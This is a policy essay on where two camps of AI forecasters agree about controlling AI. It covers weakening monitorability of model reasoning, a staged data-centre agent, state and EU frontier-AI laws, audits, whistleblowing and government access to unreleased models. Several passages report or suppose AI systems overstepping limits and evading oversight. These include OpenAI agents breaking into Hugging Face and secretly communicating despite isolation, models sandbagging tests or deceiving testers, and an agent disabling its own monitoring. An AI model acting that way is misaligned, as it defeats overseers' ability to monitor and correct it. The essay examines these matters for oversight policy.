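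Several of the controls on Narayanan and Kapoor's list require someone to notice when an AI system misbehaves. The monitor is often another AI, which reads the system's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The technical paper behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

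This looks like an early sign of what AI 2027 predicted, that controls would fail as AI improved, and it has come before AI is superhuman at most jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that monitoring is only one kind of control. Keeping an agent's computer off the internet, for example, limits the agent whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning.

The answer is sound, but strict limits also make an agent less useful. A company can risk giving an agent wide access if somebody will notice when it goes wrong and can step in. If monitoring gets worse, the company has to restrict that access. The finding is also a problem for anyone who relies on alignment, because people have used the same written reasoning to check whether alignment training worked.

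### An agent that runs a data centre

In point 10, the signatories encourage people to use AI more. They expect its benefits to come as it spreads through society, and they think people will learn its strengths and weaknesses by using it. Defenders can also use it against cyberattacks. The signatories say they don't want people to force AI into everything as fast as possible, but they don't explain where useful deployment ends and control of a critical system begins.

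There may be no natural boundary between critical systems and others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the potential harm from an agent grows with its access and the stakes of its task, both of which can increase gradually. Data centres, for example, could clearly benefit from AI but are also on the signatories' list of critical systems.

Suppose the operator of a data centre introduces an AI agent in stages. At first, the agent reads the temperature sensors and suggests cooling settings, and an engineer makes the changes. Next, the agent adjusts the cooling itself within a range set by the engineers. If a room gets too hot, a simple thermostat that the agent can't alter takes over. The agent now acts on its own, but it still doesn't control the data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor describe nuclear reactors in similar terms, with narrow automatic tools handling whatever must happen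 very fast and people controlling the overall system.

Then the operator lets the agent move customers' work between machines and restart faulty ones, which takes about 2,000 changes a day. An engineer who spent one minute checking each change would need more than 33 hours a day, so she would soon be approving changes without reading them. Checking only the riskiest 2 percent, or 40 changes, would take her 40 minutes. But if the agent picks out the risky changes, she is trusting the system she is supposed to be checking. Fixed rules outside the agent would be safer, such as requiring a person to approve any deletion of customers' data.

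In the last stage, the agent can also change access permissions, install software on every machine and turn off monitoring for maintenance. This saves the most staff time. It also amounts to autonomous control, because the agent can now remove the limits that made the earlier stages safe.

It is sensible to stop giving an AI agent more control before it can change its own limits or do serious harm that nobody could reverse in time. Both groups have reason to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor want the limits on AI to lie outside the system. The AI 2027 authors would presumably worry most about data centres that run AI, because an agent in charge of the machines it runs on could be hard to switch off.

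But a limit set for each data centre separately can miss a danger to all of them. If a thousand data centres use the same agent just to adjust their cooling, one shared fault could shut down many of them at once, even though no operator has handed over anything critical. Narayanan and Kapoor worry similarly about an agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause catastrophic data loss. They see the concentration of power as the larger problem in that case, and resilience and decentralisation as the remedy.

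Competition will also push operators towards the last stage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish. They expect the risk of costly errors, with some help from regulation, to hold companies back. But they now admit they were too confident about companies' basic precautions, so restraining companies may depend more on regulation than they first thought.

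### Handing over later

Point 7 applies to current AI systems. In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors say they think it may make sense to hand important responsibilities and decisions to AI in the future, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned, adequately controlled, or both. They add that nobody is close to that level of assurance.

The AI 2027 group wrote this footnote, despite being more worried, because it expects strong AGI, and keeping people in charge of every important decision would then become very expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, so they have less reason to plan a handover.

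The signatories do not say what would count as rigorous proof, and the two groups would probably want different evidence. Suppose the data-centre agent has managed the cooling for five years without a serious mistake. On Narayanan and Kapoor's step-by-step view, that record would justify giving it a somewhat larger job. The AI 2027 authors could reply that a misaligned agent would have had little to gain from misbehaving with the cooling, so its record is weak evidence of what it would do with the power to change permissions. Passing a safety evaluation would not settle this either, since all five agree that evaluations often miss misalignment.

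## What transparency, auditing and whistleblower rules do both want, and which exist?

The company that built an AI system holds most of the evidence that could justify giving the system more power. Point 8 is about letting other people see and check that evidence. In the joint statement in Asterisk, the signatories ask for five things. Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should evaluate the systems during training and at the end of it. Whistleblowers should have stronger protection. Outside researchers should have safe harbors, which are promises or rules that protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits and account bans.

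Both groups had asked for much of this before. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy writer who is usually wary of AI regulation, argued in TIME that companies should report major new capabilities when they first see them, publish the goals they train their models to follow and their arguments that the models are safe, and protect whistleblowers. That March, Narayanan and Kapoor had co-written a paper on safe harbors, led by Shayne Longpre. The policy part of *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends disclosure and incident reporting. Apart from audits, point 8 is roughly the two groups' earlier proposals combined.

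By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had turned parts of point 8 into law. Congress had not.

### Disclosing safety measures

Leading AI companies published safety policies before any law required them to. But a company can keep a voluntary policy vague, ignore it or drop it, and outsiders may never find out. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes these policies binding.

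California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, who set out principles for lawmakers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 was meant to put their advice into practice.

The law's full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.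 If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk. It applies when a model could help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escape control, and so contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This scope fits the concerns in "AI 2027" better than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worry about more ordinary failures.

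The AI 2027 authors want disclosure because they expect the most dangerous systems to arrive quickly, leaving outsiders little time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can step in at many points between a system's development and its use, but a regulator or a hospital needs information about the system to do so.

Disclosing a safety measure doesn't show that it works. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risks. A company that promises little therefore has few commitments to violate. The law does ban materially false statements, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

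AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep technical limits out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave nobody responsible for checking companies' disclosures.

The fines are small too. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large, and far less for the biggest. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of $10 million.

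New York enacted its RAISE Act in late 2025 and rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's model. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
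| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also makes large developers register. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney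 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and allows larger fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply by default to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the company's revenue. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

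### What small developers have to do

Opponents of such laws often argue that large companies can afford the paperwork and start-ups cannot. California's legislators largely met that objection by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing models below the computing threshold from the law's scope. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only a basic report, with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents, but the act's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one would not be fined for failing to report one. New York's act has the same gap.

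A company can be small by this definition and still have enormous resources. A start-up that raised $5 billion to build a superhuman AI researcher, and sold nothing in the meantime, would have no revenue and would not need a safety framework. That should bother the AI 2027 authors in particular, because in their scenario the most important AI systems are used inside the company that builds them.

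The computing threshold may also become outdated. Critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. But the legislature would have to adopt them, since it removed a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust who is covered.

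### Explaining why a system is safe

A framework describes a company's general plan. The signatories also want companies to explain why they believe their systems are safe, in a document that sets out the argument and evidence. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power call this a safety case.

Suppose a company claims that its new model could not help an amateur shut down a power grid, because the model failed a series of hacking tests. That follows only if the tests resembled a real attack, the testers got the model to perform as well as it could, and the model did not fail on purpose. In a safety case, the company has to defend each of these assumptions, so an outside expert can look for the weakest one. If the company reports only that the risk was "below our threshold", the expert cannot check its reasoning.

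The state laws require something closer to the second kind of report. A large developer in California that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These can go in the system card that companies already publish with major models. The report required under the European code is closer to a safety case. Companies that sign the code send regulators an explanation of why they consider a model's risks acceptable, but the public may see only a summary, or nothing.

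In a safety case, the AI 2027 authors would probably want to see how the company had ruled out that the model was deceiving its testers. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably also ask who would use the system, and with what access.

A good safety case may reveal how a company trains or protects its models, which could help a competitor or a thief. All three states therefore let companies redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company has to describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This is a reasonable compromise, but redactions can remove the part that matters, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report did.

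### Reporting incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reports for much the same reason they favour resilience. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that governments should build early warning systems and quickly pass on information that helps others strengthen their defences. A hospital can't prepare for a kind of attack it has never heard of. The AI 2027 authors have an additional reason, since an incident may be the first sign that a company's newest model is misaligned.

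The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a catastrophe, death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model, and death or injury from loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

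For example, it is unclear whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody died, so it could qualify only under the fourth kind. The developer could argue that the agents were getting around a technical barrier and not deceiving anyone, or that the break-in did not make a catastrophe more likely. The state could point out that the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and were secretly communicating. There seems to be little reason for a reporting law to leave room for this argument, especially over an attack that both groups treated as one of the most informative events of the year.

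California's legislators had deliberately narrowed the definition. According to the committee's analysis, one concession to opponents was to limit some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

The reports are also confidential. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through an online platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators, but a private hospital might still learn nothing until the next summary. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but it also weakens the early warning that Narayanan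 and Kapoor ask for.

### Independent audits

An auditor can check a company's statements without publishing its secrets. California's legislators planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, and New York's act does not require them either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them from January 2028. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the only AI law in the country that does so.

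Once a year, each large developer will have to hire an outside auditor with experience in frontier model safety. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may forbid the auditor from taking notes or require them to read documents on its premises. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short, and how well its internal controls work. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

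The joint statement's signatories want auditors to evaluate the AI systems themselves, during training and at the end of it, but Illinois requires auditors to check whether the company has followed the rules, including its own framework. If the framework says that the company will run a particular hacking test, the auditor can check that it ran the test. The audit requirement does not oblige the auditor to ask whether the test was too easy, or to run a better one.

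A yearly audit may also come too late. A company that releases a major model every two months would release six between audits. By the time a report came out, customers might have stopped using the model that worried the auditor.

AI 2027 predicts that companies will use their most powerful systems internally before anyone else sees them, which is a reason to audit systems during training. Narayanan and Kapoor had less reason to want such audits until the Hugging Face attack led them to take risks during development and testing more seriously.

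In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The law bars either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. Because there are only a few large developers to work for, losing one could put a small auditing firm out of business.

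A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would address part of this problem. The government would license and oversee the organisations that do the audits, as DLA Piper explains. An auditor that was too lenient with its customers could lose its licence. Virginia has told state officials to study a similar system.

It is also unclear who would do the work. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do demanding work inside an AI company, but METR had no legal right to be there and depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

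### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem long before an auditor does. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI showed how a company could discourage employees from talking about such problems.

Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and announced his resignation in April 2024. OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company, or even from mentioning the agreement. Anyone who refused risked losing shares that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and that news outlets estimated their value at $1.7 million to $2 million. (AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, and Kokotajlo supports one of its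 campaigns.)

In May, Vox published an investigation into the agreements. OpenAI then said it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from that ban. Anthropic, which had used similar terms, dropped them too.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Kokotajlo helped organise. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks.

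Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signers much. These laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the signers feared were not illegal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them every month, and share the reports with directors every quarter. SB 53 already contains these internal procedures, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as an Illinois improvement on California's law.

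The most useful rule may be SB 53's burden of proof for retaliation claims. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to the issues she had raised. Almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the firing, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But the rule probably wouldn't cover concerns like hers, because a protected report has to involve a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

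The act also would not have protected everything Kokotajlo wanted to do. Its new rights apply only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The act protects these employees if they take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they speak to a journalist or sign an open letter.

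The case for whistleblower protections is stronger in "AI 2027", where a handful of employees may be the only people who know how far AI has advanced. But whistleblowers can also reveal that a company has skipped ordinary precautions, which is a reason to protect them under either paper's view.

Companies' whistleblowing policies vary widely. AIWI cites a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that scored companies on whether their confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements leave employees free to raise safety concerns. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whole whistleblowing policy, but AIWI found significant problems with it, including that its promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding.

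Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would apply nationwide, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would make agreements that block whistleblower reports unenforceable. Whistleblowers could go to federal court even if their contracts required private arbitration, and could win double back pay and their legal costs. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass and expand such protections.

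### Safe harbors for outside researchers

A researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud may have to pose as a fraudster. The company's automatic filters can't easily distinguish her from a real one, so she may lose her account. She may also worry about a lawsuit if the terms of service forbid such tests.

Longpre, Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Software companies often promise not to sue people who look for security holes, and their paper asked AI companies to extend that promise to research on harmful behaviour by models.

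A fraudster could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets protection. A university could check an applicant's identity and plans before the tests began. This should stop most impostors, but it might favour researchers at well-known universities over talented amateurs.

All five signatories expect evaluations to miss misalignment often, so the AI 2027 team should welcome more people looking for it. For Narayanan and Kapoor, outside research also provides evidence about ordinary harms that a company may have little interest in studying.

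Protection for outside researchers is the part of point 8 with the least support in existing law. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act protects them from lawsuits or account bans. When lawyers refer to a "safe harbor" in these state laws, they mean a clause that lets AI companies comply by following an equivalent federal standard. Members of the public can report a critical incident to the state, so a researcher would have somewhere to send her findings, but the company could still close her account over how she got them.

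A safe harbor protects people who already have access to a model but doesn't give anyone new access. For example, it would not have lifted the limits that kept Kapoor's team from testing Anthropic's strongest model on AI research.

### Has the federal government done anything?

In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that even on transparency, auditing and safe harbors, where both sides agreed, "we are yet to see concrete federal action". They blamed the ordinary policymaking process, which needs many people and agencies to cooperate and, after decades of added procedures, gives too many of them the power to block action.

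Members of Congress have since worked on several proposals. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft that would license auditors. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill based on that draft, covering audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That bill would also let the government block unsafe models, which goes well beyond point 8. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, so the complaint still holds for legislation.

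Some federal action could undo what the states have done. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Republicans were trying again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. KPMG (2026) warned that the order could lead to legal challenges to some of those laws. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Obernolte and Trahan's draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

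If Congress overrode state laws but required licensed auditors nationwide, the country would come closer to point 8 than California and New York do now. But both groups have reason to be careful about that exchange. In their November 2026 update, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, a three-year ban on state laws could cover much of the period they worry about most, and a mistake in the federal law would be hard to fix in time. Narayanan and Kapoor want many institutions to be able to respond to AI's risks. Under the House draft, the states would lose some of that ability for three years, leaving the job to a federal government whose inaction they complained about.

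## What do both want governments to be able to see inside AI companies?

Most disclosure laws take effect when a company releases a model, but the company can do a great deal with it before then. Points 9 and 11 of the joint statement, on government expertise and secret intelligence explosions, cover that earlier period.

In Asterisk, the signatories say officials could use that expertise to evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake, to react sensibly to new developments, and to organise defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs hospital ventilators. The company can keep the model private, but it needs the software's makers to fix the flaws and the hospitals to install the fixes. They all need to be warned before a rival releases a similar model, and a government can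 warn them only if it knows about the first one.

### Months of private use

A company can start using a model internally as soon as its training ends, or even earlier. Engineers can have it write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor while other staff prepare a public version. The company may have good reasons to delay the release, since serving millions of customers takes far more chips than serving a few thousand employees, and a public version needs protection against misuse. It may also want to hide the size of its lead from rivals.

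AI companies never release some of their models. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described one of them as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. The public learned about that model because it had broken into another company.

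Public benchmarks would miss such a model. Outsiders can test only the models they can use, and otherwise depend on the scores companies choose to publish, so a public leaderboard shows roughly where the frontier was at the last release. That delay hardly matters when progress is slow, but it matters more when AI speeds up research. Suppose a company uses each model for four months before releasing it. If AI made research five times as fast, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect of a superhuman coder, the company would make 20 months of ordinary progress in that time. At their figure of 25 times for a superhuman researcher, it would make 100 months of progress. The leaderboard would therefore be most misleading in the situation that point 11 is about.

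A benchmark also measures only the model, not how a company uses it. The score is the same whether the company runs ten copies or 10,000, and whether its engineers use them to answer email or to design the next model. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is a start, but the state sees only what the companies have assessed.

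An AI company may not know what is going on inside it. For months, the models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and OpenAI noticed only after the Hugging Face attack (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). If an official had asked OpenAI beforehand whether its agents were secretly communicating, its honest answer would presumably have been no. A government that can only send questions to a company will therefore miss some of the most important problems, so it also needs people who can look inside the company for themselves.

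### What should come out

The signatories list the information that they think should flow quickly out of AI companies:

- the latest trends in what AI can do;
- the guidelines and constraints that companies try to instil in their models;
- the alignment and control techniques that companies use;
- safety incidents; and
- the results of evaluations that bear on any of these.

The items are more useful together because they can reveal problems that no single item would. If a company's internal scores doubled in three months, that might be good news. But if its monitors also missed a serious incident in that time, and it was still using control methods designed for a much weaker model, an outsider could reasonably conclude that its safety work was falling behind.

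The heading of point 11 mentions only governments, but the text says this information should reach the public, which is a much bigger request. A confidential briefing would let officials act, but independent researchers couldn't check whether the officials had understood it, and voters couldn't tell whether the officials had acted on it. However, some evaluation results, such as a detailed account of how a model broke into a power company, could help a criminal. The signatories don't explain what should stay confidential.

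### Why sign a warning about something you doubt?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world feedback to slow self-improving AI, partly because customers may not volunteer as test subjects (a point that comes up in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). If this is right, a secret intelligence explosion should be the least likely kind, because a company that hides its models gets less of the feedback they need.

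They signed point 11 anyway, partly because it is a conditional statement. Someone can agree that it would be dangerous if AI improved rapidly in secret while thinking that this will almost certainly never happen.

The signatories' main argument, though, is that secrecy hinders oversight and coordination however much AI changes the world. The hospital example requires only that a company knows about a danger and the people who could reduce it don't. It doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, or even on a model much better than the ones people already use. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience than "AI 2027" does, so they arguably have more use for this kind of warning.

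They also want early warning if they are wrong about self-improvement. Outsiders can test released models, but the best evidence is inside the companies.

"AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027" probably differ on how quickly governments need the information. If AI improves gradually, a careful report twice a year might be enough. But if a company could make years of progress in one quarter, a report at the end of that quarter would reach the government only after the progress had happened.

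### Who can look inside now?

Four public bodies are relevant, and only the European one has a clear legal right to demand access to a model.

| Body | Role | Size | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Tests AI models and develops standards | $10 million a year | Voluntary |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Researches and tests advanced AI for the government | About $80 million a year | Voluntary |
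| AI Office (European Union) | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Legal power, but uncertain for models used only in-house |
| Super Intelligence Force (United States) | Presidential task force on AI | No known figure | No known power |

Most of the leading AI companies are American, but the American testing centre is small. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power, and METR needed eleven weeks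 to study a single company.

The centre has had other problems this year. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress started asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre is supposed to examine, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

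The centre still does some work. In October, through a partnership with CAISSI, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Such a test may help officials spot a dangerous model, but it would not show them that a company's research had suddenly sped up.

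CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news website The Information, describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection already existed informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

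Both could happen. If AI progress became very fast, direct access to the president would be valuable. But the signatories also want members of the public to be informed, and a centre that reports to the White House and publishes nothing does little to inform them.

The public can see little of the rest of the federal testing system. In August, Tucker (2026) wrote in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details were confidential. That month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the framework applied to models that companies use only internally.

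The government has shown more power over releases. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan says this happened with few rules and little transparency. Blocking a release may prevent misuse by customers, but the company can presumably keep using the model for its own research. That widens the gap, discussed in point 11, between what its employees have and what everyone else has.

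The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The White House later told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established it and had also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. An intelligence chief could be well placed to notice a secret project abroad, but it is much less clear whether he will have the staff or legal authority to inspect one in California.

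Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and does more public research, including the work on monitoring described earlier. The British government set it up in 2023 without legal power to demand models, so its access has depended on agreements with companies, which could decline to share anything they wanted to hide.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the act's computing threshold, which may be well before release. But the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but also states that models posing systemic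 risk should always be subject to the rules. A company that used its strongest model only for its own research in California could argue that it had put nothing on the European market, and the dispute could continue after the model was no longer in use.

### The companies' own warnings

Governments can learn from public statements that AI companies want to automate their research. The joint statement noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were openly planning to do so. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this was speeding up its work. It said that the trend, taken far enough, points to a system that designs its own successor. The company added that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

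On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing the whole frontier together. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

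Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) gives the full text and a count of 1,224 signatures at publication. The programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI said development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the letter was published that he had discussed the need for a slowdown.

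One early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was notably absent. These percentages probably understate support among researchers, since the totals include lawyers, salespeople and other staff. Anthropic's higher share may also reflect who applies to work there. The letter is still better evidence coming from people who can see unreleased models than it would be from outsiders, although readers have to take the signers' word for what they have seen.

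The letter was also deliberately vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, called it decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft and thought it had to be to get so many important people to sign.

The letter doesn't mention opening up the companies' internal work, but Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, called for this in his own statement. He wanted to begin with stronger transparency at home about training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, and the risks and safeguards. He argued that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information to make them. His proposal is nearly the same as point 11.

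Of the joint statement's signatories, Kokotajlo responded to the letter at once, publishing new probabilities for how governments and companies would handle AI that were noticeably more hopeful than his earlier ones. He attributed the change largely to the letter and partly to other evidence from the previous two months or so, and warned that the numbers were only guesses. Dean Ball, who had argued for transparency with Kokotajlo in TIME in 2024, now works at OpenAI and signed the letter. Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded publicly.

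### Everything but the weights

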